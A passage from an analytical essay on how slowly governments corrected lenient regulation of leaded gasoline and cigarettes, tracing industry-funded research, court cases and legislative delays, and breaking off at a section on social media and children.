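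Historians disagree about which other governments followed with bans. Kovarik lists Philadelphia and New Jersey, while Rosner and Markowitz list Philadelphia, New York State and many unnamed places. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* also mentions New York State, but it draws on Rosner and Markowitz's work. New York City's ban is the most certain because newspapers reported it at the time, including Wellington's New Zealand Times in *Petrol Madness* (January 1925). Philadelphia's is nearly as certain. The two statewide bans are more doubtful, since Kovarik also says that officials in parts of the East discouraged sales without formally prohibiting them. Ethyl kept selling in the Midwest.

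### How sales resumed

The bans rested partly on a mistaken fear. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on poison gas, told reporters that a car breaking down on Fifth Avenue might drive passers-by mad. According to Kovarik, Henderson was thinking of GM's plan to carry undiluted tetraethyl lead in a second tank, which GM had already abandoned. In ordinary use the additive was diluted about a thousandfold and was unlikely to drive any motorist mad.

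Henderson soon changed his argument. In April 1925 he told a meeting of safety engineers that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed the problem. By then, he said, people would own many cars that could run on nothing else. Seventy years later, Coate and Morris modelled this mechanism, in which firms make investments that rely on a permission and so make it harder to withdraw.

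In May 1925 Ethyl stopped selling the additive everywhere. The minutes of the Surgeon General's conference on 20 May, in the United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), show that sales had already stopped, although Rosner and Markowitz write that the company announced this at the end of the conference. Henry Vaughan, a health official from Detroit, objected that it made no sense for the conference to ask the company to stop something it had already stopped. A company representative said the board had made the decision unanimously and without any pressure.

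The Secretary of the Interior opened the conference assuming that it would take some days, but it lasted only from ten in the morning until a quarter to six. Kovarik cites a newspaper report that the organisers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have safer additives, but dropped the idea at the last minute. Leaving them out helped Ethyl, whose main defence was that no substitute existed. Midgley had told the American Chemical Society in April that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that could prevent engine knock. Kovarik found papers in GM's archives showing that Midgley and his colleagues had studied alcohol and benzene for years and knew that both worked.

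At the conference, Frank Howard of Standard Oil mentioned one substitute, benzol, a fuel consisting mainly of benzene. By his company's figures, blends containing benzol had made up 70 per cent of the motor gasoline used in Baltimore in 1923. Howard brought this up because benzol is also a cumulative poison. Alcohol was the safer substitute, but it would have been less profitable for companies that controlled the lead additive.

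The conference could not ban leaded gasoline because, as the Surgeon General explained, federal law gave the Public Health Service no power over such products, only a duty to investigate them and inform the public. Two health experts therefore proposed a resolution asking for sales to remain suspended while a committee studied the danger. Howard said that his side would be inclined to agree, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference taking such action. After much redrafting, the delegates endorsed "as wise" Ethyl's own decision to stop sales temporarily, which left the company to decide when to resume them. They also asked for a publicly funded report by January.

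The committee examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, mostly drivers and garage workers. Of these, 134 worked with leaded gasoline, 57 did similar jobs without it, and 61 came from factories with heavy exposure to lead dust. The garage workers who handled leaded gasoline had more damaged red blood cells, but the committee found no obvious lead poisoning among them. It examined no children, and the drivers had used the fuel for only about two years.

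A committee member estimated the lead in city air from an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik points out that the test engine had run for only 1,000 hours. An engine may store lead while deposits are building up, but it cannot store most of the lead it burns indefinitely. Independent researchers who measured street air in the 1960s found far more lead than the committee had estimated.

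In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" at present for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that the states regulated it. *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation* contains draft rules for factories, mixing plants, distributors and garages. Workers making the additive would have regular blood tests, and manufacturers would dye the concentrated fluid so that the finished gasoline would leave stains and people would not use it for cleaning. The document also notes that city and state officials had reported no known injuries from the diluted fuel, but that workers who fell ill might have left their jobs before anyone examined them.

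The committee also warned that if use became widespread, longer exposure might cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character". It urged Congress to pay for further studies under the Surgeon General. One member, David Edsall of Harvard, had complained in December that the committee would present a "half-baked report" unless it studied the effects on other people. Congress did not fund the studies, and Ethyl's product returned to the market in 1926. New York City kept its ban until 1928.

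Emery Hayhurst, a specialist in industrial disease who advised Ohio's health department, explained in a private letter in May 1925 why he favoured leaded gasoline. He agreed with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body, but he feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions. This sounds like the deference to business that Lindblom described, but the letter is weak evidence of what an independent official would have thought, because Hayhurst was also a consultant to Ethyl and had secretly passed the arguments of Ethyl's critics to the government.

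### Forty years of industry research

Robert Kehoe took over the research that the committee had wanted the government to do, and he found no evidence of a hazard. He was Ethyl's medical director, a professor at the University of Cincinnati and the head of a laboratory named after Charles Kettering, who ran research at GM. At the 1925 conference, Kehoe had said that his own data were inconclusive. Three years later he wrote that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry rather than the public should pay for further studies.

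Kehoe argued that people naturally absorb lead, that the body can cope with it, that it is harmless below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. He supported this with experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months and sometimes years. Based on the results, he put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, a figure doctors used to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

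If Kehoe was right, finding lead in someone's blood did not prove that it had harmed them. A critic had to show that people below the threshold were ill. Kehoe was looking for the recognisable signs of lead poisoning in adults, so a child who learned to read a little late would not have counted. According to Kovarik, the industry attacked any study that did find harm as imperfect and insisted that public health advocates had to prove their case.

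Type Investigations (2000) goes further and asserts that the companies underwrote and controlled all research on the health effects of leaded gasoline for more than four decades. It is hard to prove that they controlled all of it, but one Public Health Service official did remark that it was extremely unusual in medicine for a single small group to do all the research on a subject. In 1943 Randolph Byers, who was outside that group, reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had suffered lead poisoning, not necessarily from gasoline. Lead companies offered him research funds and threatened to sue when he refused, and the work stopped.

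This case differs from the manufactured doubt that Weatherall and colleagues modelled, because there were few independent results to select from. Nearly every study came from the same laboratory and relied on the same idea of what was normal, so more trials per study would not have helped officials much.

Rival firms that sold gasoline without lead might have warned the public about it. In the 1930s the Cushing refining company advertised that its gasoline needed "no dangerous chemicals". In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Cushing to stop disparaging Ethyl and declared leaded gasoline entirely safe for motorists and the public. Some 10,000 of the country's 12,000 wholesalers held a licence from Ethyl, which refused licences to wholesalers who sold alcohol blends. The government prosecuted Ethyl under the antitrust laws and won in the Supreme Court in 1940, but by then nearly every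 American brand except Sunoco contained lead.

The permission even became more generous. In 1959 the Public Health Service approved a request from Ethyl to put more lead in each gallon.

### Patterson's lead and Needleman's teeth

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology with no background in medicine, challenged Kehoe. Patterson was trying to calculate the age of the Earth from meteorites, in which uranium slowly decays into lead. His measurements kept going wrong because lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair contaminated his samples. After working out how to keep them clean, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for the natural level of lead.

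In September 1965 Patterson published an article estimating that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had assumed that if most people carried some lead, it must be normal. But a comparison group in which everyone has breathed leaded exhaust can't show how much lead people would carry without it.

Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified before a Senate committee in 1966. Patterson lost his research funding, and members of his university's board who worked for the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him. With other funding, he then studied Arctic ice and ocean sediments, which contained much more lead in the layers laid down since the industrial revolution.

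Patterson had shown that people's exposure to lead was unnatural, but not that it harmed them. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the European history cited above, took up that question in the 1970s. Blood tests had been a poor guide to a child's past exposure, but lead stays in teeth, so Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from about 2,500 primary school children. They measured the lead in the teeth and compared it with how the children did at school. After accounting for other influences, such as family income and social position, they found that every measure of school performance fell as lead rose.

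A study of this kind can't exclude every other cause, and the children in Needleman's study might have got their lead from old paint as well as from gasoline. But researchers elsewhere found similar results, and the reduction of lead in gasoline provided a separate test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in 1983 that the amount of lead used in gasoline had fallen by 50 per cent between 1976 and 1980, and the level in people's blood by 37 per cent. Lindblom argued in 1959 that each small step in policy tests the predictions behind earlier ones, but this test came half a century after the fuel went on sale.

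The industry attacked Needleman too. In 1982 a scientist working with lead companies accused him of manipulating his data, but an EPA advisory council dismissed the charge. A law firm that represented Ethyl suggested a second inquiry, held at the National Institutes of Health in 1991, which also cleared him.

### The phase-down

Kovarik reports that when the United States finally acted, taking lead out of gasoline was the best way to meet a new law on other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 per cent cut in carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel from cars. Carmakers planned to achieve this with catalytic converters, which use a metal such as platinum to turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it. In January 1970, eight years after GM had sold its share of Ethyl, GM's president, Edward Cole, called for lead to be removed from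 gasoline. An Ethyl executive complained of a witch hunt.

The health case was slower to win official support. In 1972 the EPA asked the federal health department for a medical basis for reducing lead, and the department answered that no data showed leaded gasoline was a hazard. According to EBSCO, the EPA issued a rule on 10 January 1973 to protect emission controls and a separate one on 6 December to protect health, especially children's. The December rule required refiners to cut the average lead content of all their gasoline from 1.7 grams a gallon in 1975 to 0.5 grams in 1979.

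Ethyl sued, and in late 1974 a panel of federal appeals judges threw out the health rule as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court restored it in March 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm. The industry had been able to demand that proof for fifty years, but no longer had a legal right to it.

In 1981 a task force on regulatory relief under Vice President George Bush proposed to relax or abolish the limits on lead in gasoline. The administration reversed itself in 1982. In 1983 the EPA estimated that the benefits of reducing lead exceeded the costs by $700 million. The agency lowered the limit for leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.5 in July 1985, and to 0.1 in January 1986. A complete ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

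Other countries took longer. Ethyl reported that its overseas business had grown tenfold between 1964 and 1981, so falling sales in America did not necessarily mean falling profits. In 1996 the World Bank recommended a worldwide phase-out and estimated that it would save more than ten times the cost of switching in health care. The European Union banned most leaded gasoline in 2000, and the last country stopped selling it for road vehicles in 2021.

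In the mid-1970s American children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Needleman and Gee report that researchers now find damage to the nervous system at 5 micrograms and below, less than a third of that average. By 1996 the average had fallen to 3.6. Kovarik cites a 2010 United Nations assessment that put the worldwide toll of leaded gasoline at close to 1.1 million deaths and economic losses of $2.4 trillion a year. The dollar figure depends heavily on the value assigned to a death or a loss of intelligence, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

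### How long each repair took

The restrictions of 1924 varied in length. New York City's ban began fifteen months before the committee's report and lasted more than three years. Most other local bans were shorter, and Ethyl's nationwide suspension lasted a little over nine months. The industry regained most of its market within two years, but regained New York, the largest city in that market, only later.

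How long the permission took to correct depends mainly on when credible evidence first appeared. Clark's 1922 letter was a good prediction based on what chemists and doctors already knew about lead, but he had taken no measurements on streets. The 1926 committee described the danger of slow poisoning and how to look for it. Patterson's 1965 article provided strong evidence that the public's exposure was far above natural levels. The table uses January 1986 as the date of effective repair in the United States, because the limit of 0.1 grams removed nearly all the remaining lead.

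| Starting point | Years until January 1986 | Years until road use ended worldwide in 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clark's letter, October 1922 | 63 | 99 |
| The committee's report, January 1926 | 60 | 95 |
| Patterson's article, September 1965 | 20 | 56 |

The strict figure for the correction lag in the United States is 20 years, counting from evidence rather than from a prediction. This makes the process look faster than it was, because it leaves out four decades in which hardly anyone outside the industry looked for evidence. Even so, it is about sixteen times as long as the fifteen months for the ban.

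The bans of 1924 were sound, so this gap does not prove asymmetric correction. New York's health board may have acted out of an exaggerated fear of sudden madness, but later evidence showed that it was right to keep leaded gasoline off the streets and that lifting the bans was a mistake. The case shows an industry quickly escaping a sound burden, but it is not evidence of how fast governments remove mistaken ones.

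The speed of the original ban also suggests that deference to business doesn't explain the whole delay. New York City closed the country's biggest market to some of its most powerful companies in five days. In 1924, unlike in the following decades, the victims were few, identifiable and on the front page. The companies also made their plants safer within about three years of the first known death, even though unsafe plants saved them money, as leaded exhaust did. The comparison is imperfect, because enclosing the machinery cost far less than giving up the product. Still, the same companies and officials responded much faster to the danger that killed people in a week than to the danger from exhaust.

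Lindblom also expected policymakers to learn from their earlier steps, but on leaded gasoline they had forgotten them. Kovarik was told that none of the lawyers in the 1974 lawsuits knew anything about the 1920s debate. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, although it had reported New York's ban sixty years earlier.

### One industry against another

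The phase-down began when lead became a problem for carmakers. Whether that counts for or against the hypothesis of asymmetric correction depends on how much of the reduction in lead was due to the catalytic converter, which can be roughly estimated. In 1973 the average gallon of American gasoline contained 2.2 grams of lead. By 1985, after ten years of new cars that needed unleaded fuel, only 40 per cent of gasoline was still leaded. If that gasoline had contained as much lead per gallon as in 1973, the average over all gasoline would have been 0.88 grams a gallon, a fall of 60 per cent. At the actual limit of 1.1 grams per leaded gallon, the average was about 0.44 grams, and at the 1986 limit of 0.1 grams it was about 0.04, a fall of 98 per cent from 1973.

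Converters alone might thus have removed more than half of the lead by 1985, and the rest would have gone gradually as people scrapped their old cars. The EPA also limited the lead in leaded gasoline on health grounds, which removed most of the remainder much sooner. Converters made these limits easier to adopt, because refiners were already producing unleaded gasoline and filling stations were selling it.

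Leaded gasoline was a profitable error for GM while it owned half of Ethyl. By 1970 it was a burdening error for GM but still a profitable one for Ethyl. The EPA required unleaded gasoline three years after Cole asked for it. Clark, Henderson and Patterson, who had asked for less exposure to lead on health grounds, waited much longer. To that extent the history fits the hypothesis, but there were businesses on both sides, and GM, unlike Cushing in 1936, was large enough to challenge Ethyl.

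GM and the other carmakers needed converters because voters were angry about smog and Congress had responded, not because they were concerned about children's health. In 1969 they had settled a federal lawsuit accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. Public pressure did force the change, but over pollutants other than lead. The carmakers' choice of a device that could not tolerate lead was partly luck. Ethyl proposed a converter that could, and if it had worked, the EPA would have had to rely on the medical evidence alone, which the government's own health department had declined to supply in 1972.

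## Cigarettes: early evidence and late regulation

For four decades, hardly anyone outside the lead industry looked for evidence that leaded exhaust was harming the public, so ignorance explains part of the delay in regulating leaded fuel. It explains much less of the delay in regulating cigarettes. Independent researchers published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General's advisers accepted it in 1964, but Congress did not authorise a federal agency to regulate cigarettes until 2009.

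### The studies of 1950

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis. Others suspected exhaust fumes, road tar or tobacco. Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, both smoked, and they expected the cause to be exhaust fumes or road tar.

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reports a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. Twenty London hospitals notified Doll and Hill of lung cancer patients. An interviewer asked each patient in detail about smoking, then asked the same questions of a patient who did not have cancer but was of the same sex and similar age, and usually in the same hospital. This produced 709 pairs, 649 of them pairs of men.

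| Men | Smokers | Non-smokers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| With other diseases | 622 | 27 |

Nearly all the men smoked, so the percentages of smokers in the two groups look similar, but the odds differ by a factor of 14. The odds that a lung cancer patient smoked were 647 to 2, or about 324 to 1, compared with 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1, for the other patients. For a rare disease, this ratio is close to the relative risk, which is how many times likelier a smoker is to get the disease than a non-smoker. Thun's *When truth is unwelcome* also gives a figure of 14, and calculates nearly 7 for the largest American study of that year. The British figure is imprecise because only two of the lung cancer patients were non-smokers. If there had been four, the ratio would have been 7. Among the men who smoked, 26 per cent of those with lung cancer had been smoking at least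 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of the others.

The interviewers usually knew who had cancer and might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill checked this by looking at 209 patients whom the interviewers had believed to have lung cancer because of a wrong diagnosis. These patients had smoked about as much as the others without the disease. Cancer could not have caused the smoking, since the patients had started smoking first, and Doll and Hill could think of nothing that would cause both. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer. Patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who didn't, which did not fit this conclusion.

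The American study was by Ernest Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a well-known surgeon and heavy smoker. Of 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3 per cent had averaged less than a cigarette a day over the previous 20 years, compared with 14.6 per cent of other hospital patients of similar ages. Three smaller studies published within the same nine months also linked smoking with lung cancer. German researchers had reported similar results in 1939 and 1943, but, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, English-speaking scientists rarely cited this work until much later.

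Most doctors were unconvinced. Thun attributes this partly to the unfamiliar method and partly to most of them being smokers. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* hesitated over one of the smaller studies until it received Wynder and Graham's. Because of these doubts, researchers began to follow large groups of healthy people and record who died. After 44 months of the American Cancer Society's study, men who had smoked only cigarettes were dying of lung cancer at ten times the rate of men who had never smoked. The tobacco companies did not cause the doctors' early scepticism, and a few years of it would have been reasonable after any surprising result.

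### The Frank Statement and what the companies knew

Late in 1953 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the meeting led to a joint research body that Hill & Knowlton ran for the industry from the floor below its own offices. The companies announced it on 4 January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. The text survives in a court file, *Jan. 4, 1954*. The sponsors, who included associations of tobacco growers and warehouses as well as manufacturers, told smokers that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer. They promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and said, "We believe the products we make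 are not injurious to health."

Some executives may have been sincere, since a lawyer for the industry later recalled that many officials in 1953 expected the charges to prove false. Their own scientists were less confident. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco toured laboratories in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one of the people he had met believed that smoking caused the disease. Alan Rodgman of Reynolds wrote in 1962 that much of his department's data on smoke remained unpublished because it concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer, or material that the company might patent.

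The research committee did little to settle the question. Its scientific director testified in a 1960 trial that it had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke, and it did not sponsor epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by its successor, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. In the formal model of manufactured doubt, the propagandist passes on real but misleading studies. This committee instead paid mostly for research on other matters, which still allowed the companies to say, year after year, that research was under way. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, described the strategy of the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought it had succeeded in politics and in the courts but was failing with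 the public.

Public opinion changed slowly. In January 1954, 41 per cent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and in 1999, 92 per cent did. It is hard to tell how much faster opinion would have changed without the campaign, since smokers have their own reasons to discount bad news. But in 1977 a researcher told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive advertising, that almost half of smokers had not fully accepted that smoking was dangerous.

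Outsiders know about the memos of Teague, Rodgman and Panzer because of lawsuits. Lindblom counted a firm's rights over its own information among the veto powers of business, but a court can override those rights by ordering a defendant to hand over relevant documents. Individual smokers had sued since the 1950s with almost no success. In the 1990s, states sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and they could afford to demand and read millions of pages of documents. Researchers published their first studies of internal industry documents in 1995.

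The documents also changed how governments viewed cooperation with the industry. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 plan, written for a large British tobacco company, which shows that the companies knew voluntary agreements on labels and marketing were ineffective. The companies promoted these agreements to head off binding rules and gain access to ministers. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of* describes how companies used lawyers and consultants to put carefully prepared messages before a scientific committee advising the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and were satisfied with the committee's report. Litigation obtained information that no regulator had been able to demand, but only some forty years after Teague wrote his review.

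### How a warning law protected the companies

In November 1962 the Surgeon General set up an advisory committee, which published *Smoking and Health* on 11 January 1964. The committee had 29 case-control studies of lung cancer since 1939 to draw on, and seven studies that had followed people over time. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts that smokers in the seven follow-up studies died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The committee dismissed two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. The company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and had no record of which workers smoked.

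The FTC proposed warnings within weeks, and in June 1964 it issued a rule requiring one on every pack and in every advertisement. It suggested warning that smoking "is dangerous to health" and "may cause death from cancer and other diseases", in wording reproduced by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. A House committee immediately opened hearings and asked the FTC to wait, and the FTC agreed. The historian Sarah Milov told the journalist Friedman that the industry wanted Congress to handle regulation because it expected lawmakers to protect its interests.

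Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act in July 1965, and the FTC's rule never took effect. EBSCO's *Federal Law Requires Cigarette Warning Labels* quotes the new warning as "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It did not mention death or cancer, and it appeared only on packs. The Act also preempted state rules by barring states from requiring any other health statement on packs, or any at all in advertisements. Congress placed the same bar on federal agencies, although the part covering advertisements lapsed in 1969. The U.S. Code (2008) gives the law's declared purposes as informing the public and, as far as that allowed, protecting commerce from varied and confusing rules.

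There is a reasonable argument for a single national label, since fifty different ones would raise costs and might confuse travellers, but a national label can still carry a strong warning, and advertisements can carry warnings even when packs are uniform. The Act removed most of what Lindblom calls watchdogs. Without it, one state might have required a blunt warning and its neighbour a mild one, and people could have seen which worked better.

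In 1970 Congress passed a second law, which banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television but also barred states from restricting other cigarette advertising on health grounds. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this law prevented smokers from suing over inadequate warnings in later advertisements, though they could still sue for fraud. In court, cigarette companies also argued that smokers had always known the risks.

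### Thirty years later: the FDA, the states and the 2009 Act

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes, arguing that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. It issued rules to restrict sales and advertising to minors. The companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court struck the rules down by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes because it had found them unsafe, and that Congress could not have intended a ban because the six tobacco laws it had passed since 1965 assumed cigarettes would stay on the market. The weak 1965 statute thus helped defeat stronger regulation 35 years later. The Court treated a small step as evidence that Congress wanted to go no further, whereas Lindblom had expected each small step to make the next one easier to judge.

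The states had more success. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and to close the Tobacco Institute and the research body that had grown out of the Frank Statement. This was partly mutual adjustment, because the states had become a powerful party that lost money from smoking. But the payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so the settlement also gave the states a financial interest in the industry's survival.

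The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act finally gave the FDA authority over cigarettes in June 2009. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported it, while smaller rivals complained that restrictions on advertising would protect its lead. Stigler's capture theory predicts this kind of regulation. The Act prohibits the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. It banned fruit and sweet flavours but left menthol, which had a far larger market, for the FDA to decide on later.

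Several measures that the Act required or allowed are still not in force. The Act directed the FDA to require colour pictures of the effects of smoking on cigarette packs, but a court struck down the first version of the rule in 2012. The FDA's *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* proposed a second version in 2019, with more warnings than Congress had listed. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*, a federal appeals court has upheld the delay of that version because the agency probably lacked the power to add two new warnings.

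The FDA proposed to ban menthol cigarettes in 2022. Menthol cools the throat, which makes smoke easier to inhale. Researchers estimated that a ban could prevent 650,000 early deaths over forty years. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) reports that the agency received 175,000 comments, and that 97 per cent of them were form letters against the ban. Nearly half of the letters used the wording of campaigns by Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, or Reynolds American. The Biden administration postponed the ban indefinitely in April 2024, citing the volume of comments, and the government dropped it in 2025.

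The letters may have mattered less than the election. Steven Balla, who studies rulemaking at George Washington University, told The Examination that agencies usually respond to the substance of comments and ignore their number. About 80 per cent of Black smokers use menthols, and President Biden needed Black voters. Some civil rights and police organisations had warned him that a ban would lead to illicit sales and biased policing. Researchers found no such effects after Canada and the European Union banned menthol. Several of the organisations had received money from the tobacco industry, though that does not prove their concern was insincere.

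In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the FDA also proposed to cut the nicotine in cigarettes to a level too low to sustain addiction. The proposal is not binding until the agency issues a final rule, and the FDA's priorities have since changed. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reports that the agency has loosened its regulation of new vapes and nicotine pouches, and that current and former officials think hundreds more products could reach the market. This may not be a mistake if smokers switch to vapes and pouches, which are probably much less harmful than cigarettes, but it will be if the products mainly attract teenagers who would never have smoked.

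Britain has gone further with the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which Parliament completed in April 2026. From 1 January 2027, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026), it will be an offence to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The minimum age will in effect rise by a year every year, and people who can already buy cigarettes legally will always be able to. British American Tobacco and Imperial Brands both have their headquarters in Britain, so the presence of large companies doesn't always prevent strict laws. However, the ban comes 76 years after Doll and Hill's article, and cigarette manufacturers have closed their British factories, so few jobs were at risk.

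### Where the time went

The table divides the American correction lag by stage of the correction loop. In the table, the lag starts with Wynder and Graham's article in May 1950, the scientific stage ends with the Surgeon General's report, and the decision to repair is the 2009 Act.

| Stage | Period | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing the cause | May 1950 to January 1964 | 13.5 |
| Reaching the agenda | January to June 1964 | 0.5 |
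| Deciding | June 1964 to June 2009 | 45 |
| Enforcing | June 2009 to December 2026, unfinished | 17.5 |
| Total so far | | 76.5 |

None of the 76.5 years was spent noticing the harm, because statisticians had already noticed the rise in lung cancer. Of those years, 63 (about 82 per cent) came after the government's own advisers had accepted the evidence. The share is higher if one counts the studies of the 1950s as having already settled the question.

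The choice of 2009 is debatable, since Congress had already passed several tobacco laws, and a law that authorises regulation doesn't by itself prevent deaths. Another possible end date is about 2004, when the proportion of American adults who smoked had fallen to half its 1965 level. The lag would then be 54 years, 40 of them after the Surgeon General's report. With either end date, better science could have shortened the lag by at most about fourteen years.

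Congress took 13 months to displace the FTC's rule, which would have reduced the companies' sales, but 45 years to give an agency authority over cigarettes. The rule was sound, so its quick removal, like that of the bans on leaded gasoline, did not correct a burdening error. The fast and slow responses are more comparable here than in the lead case, though, because the same legislature was dealing with the same product and evidence.

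### Smokers, farmers and tax collectors

The delay may have had causes other than business influence. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965. Many were addicted, many enjoyed smoking, and most could vote. Any government would hesitate to ban a product that so many people used every day, even if no powerful industry sold it. Some people would also deny that permitting cigarettes is a mistake, since adults may reasonably accept a risk they understand.

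Smokers' demand explains why Congress has never banned cigarettes, but it explains the 1965 Act poorly. A blunter warning would have taken nothing away from smokers, and respect for informed choice is a reason to have one. It was the companies that stood to lose from it. Smokers' demand more plausibly explains the resistance to the menthol and nicotine rules, which would change what smokers can buy. Addiction helps explain why smoking fell slowly even after people knew the danger. Addiction also made delay more harmful, because a teenager who started smoking during the debate often could not stop when it ended.

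Tobacco farming probably contributed a great deal to the delay. Growers lived in a few southern states whose senators and representatives held senior positions in Congress for decades. Their influence was narrower than the privileged position of business that Lindblom described in 1977. Few Americans outside those states would have lost work if tobacco had declined, but a concentrated local interest can control a veto point in Congress. In 2004 Congress paid growers and owners of growing rights about $10 billion to end the old system of quotas and price supports, and the Tobacco Control Act passed five years later. Lindblom had suggested buying out the opposition, and the buyout may have helped the act pass, although a change of president and new majorities in Congress are also likely reasons.

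Tax revenue is a weaker explanation, at least for the federal government. The federal cigarette tax brought in about $2 billion a year in the mid-1960s, a little under 2 per cent of federal receipts. Congress left it at eight cents a pack from 1951 until 1983, while inflation removed nearly three-quarters of its value. A government that protected cigarettes for revenue would probably have raised the tax. The industry had good reason to keep it low. *Impact of tobacco industry and other corporations* describes how tobacco companies opposed the Clinton administration's initial plan for a tax of two dollars a pack, and by late 1994 were willing to accept an increase of 45 cents spread over five years. The health care bill that the tax would have funded failed, for many reasons besides tobacco.

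### How far smoking fell anyway

The most serious objection to calling this a failure of muddling through is that smoking fell greatly without a ban, and much of the fall came before 2009. About 11 per cent of American adults smoked in the early 2020s, roughly a quarter of the 1965 proportion. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that 80 per cent of British men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30 per cent did by 2005.

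No single law accounts for this. Newspapers reported the studies, doctors advised their patients to stop, states raised taxes, and employers, airlines and cities restricted smoking indoors. Doll and Hill had mentioned early evidence that price matters. After the British government sharply raised the tobacco duty in 1947, many people smoked much less, though they often returned to their old habits within months. A tax has to stay high to have a lasting effect, and several American states eventually kept theirs high. Smoke-free rules protected non-smokers and also made smoking less convenient. The industry fought these measures too, and in the 1980s it sent a federal agency a large number of letters opposing smoking restrictions on airlines, but it could not fight the rules in every workplace and city at once.

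Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed 17.7 million people in the United States between 1964 and 2012, and that another 8 million would have died if people had gone on smoking as they had before the Surgeon General's report. On these estimates, the decline in smoking prevented 31 per cent of the 25.7 million deaths that would otherwise have occurred. The estimate of deaths prevented is less certain than the estimate of deaths caused, because nobody can observe how many people would have smoked if the country had never learned of the danger.

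Not all of the 17.7 million deaths were due to delay. Many of those people had already smoked for decades by 1964, and some would have smoked whatever the warning. But many others started after that, while federal law required a warning only on the pack and the companies were still telling them the harm was unproven.

Mutual adjustment was most effective where a doctor, an employer or a city could act without anyone else's permission. Regulation of advertising and cigarette contents depended on Congress, the FDA and the federal courts, any of which could block a measure for years. American manufacturers can still sell menthol cigarettes, and packs still carry warnings that Congress wrote in 1984.

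## Social media and children: a correction still under way

By 1964 the American government's advisers agreed that cigarettes caused lung cancer. Researchers have reached no such agreement on whether social media damages children's mental health, so it is disputed whether light regulation was a mistake. If it was, the mistake is a profitable one, because platforms earn advertising revenue from the time teenagers spend on them. If social media isn't harmful, there is no correction lag to measure, and the age limits that governments are now adopting are false positives. The damage may also come from particular features, such as endless feeds and notifications at night, in which case light regulation was a mistake but an age limit is a poorly targeted way to correct it.

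### The evidence on harm

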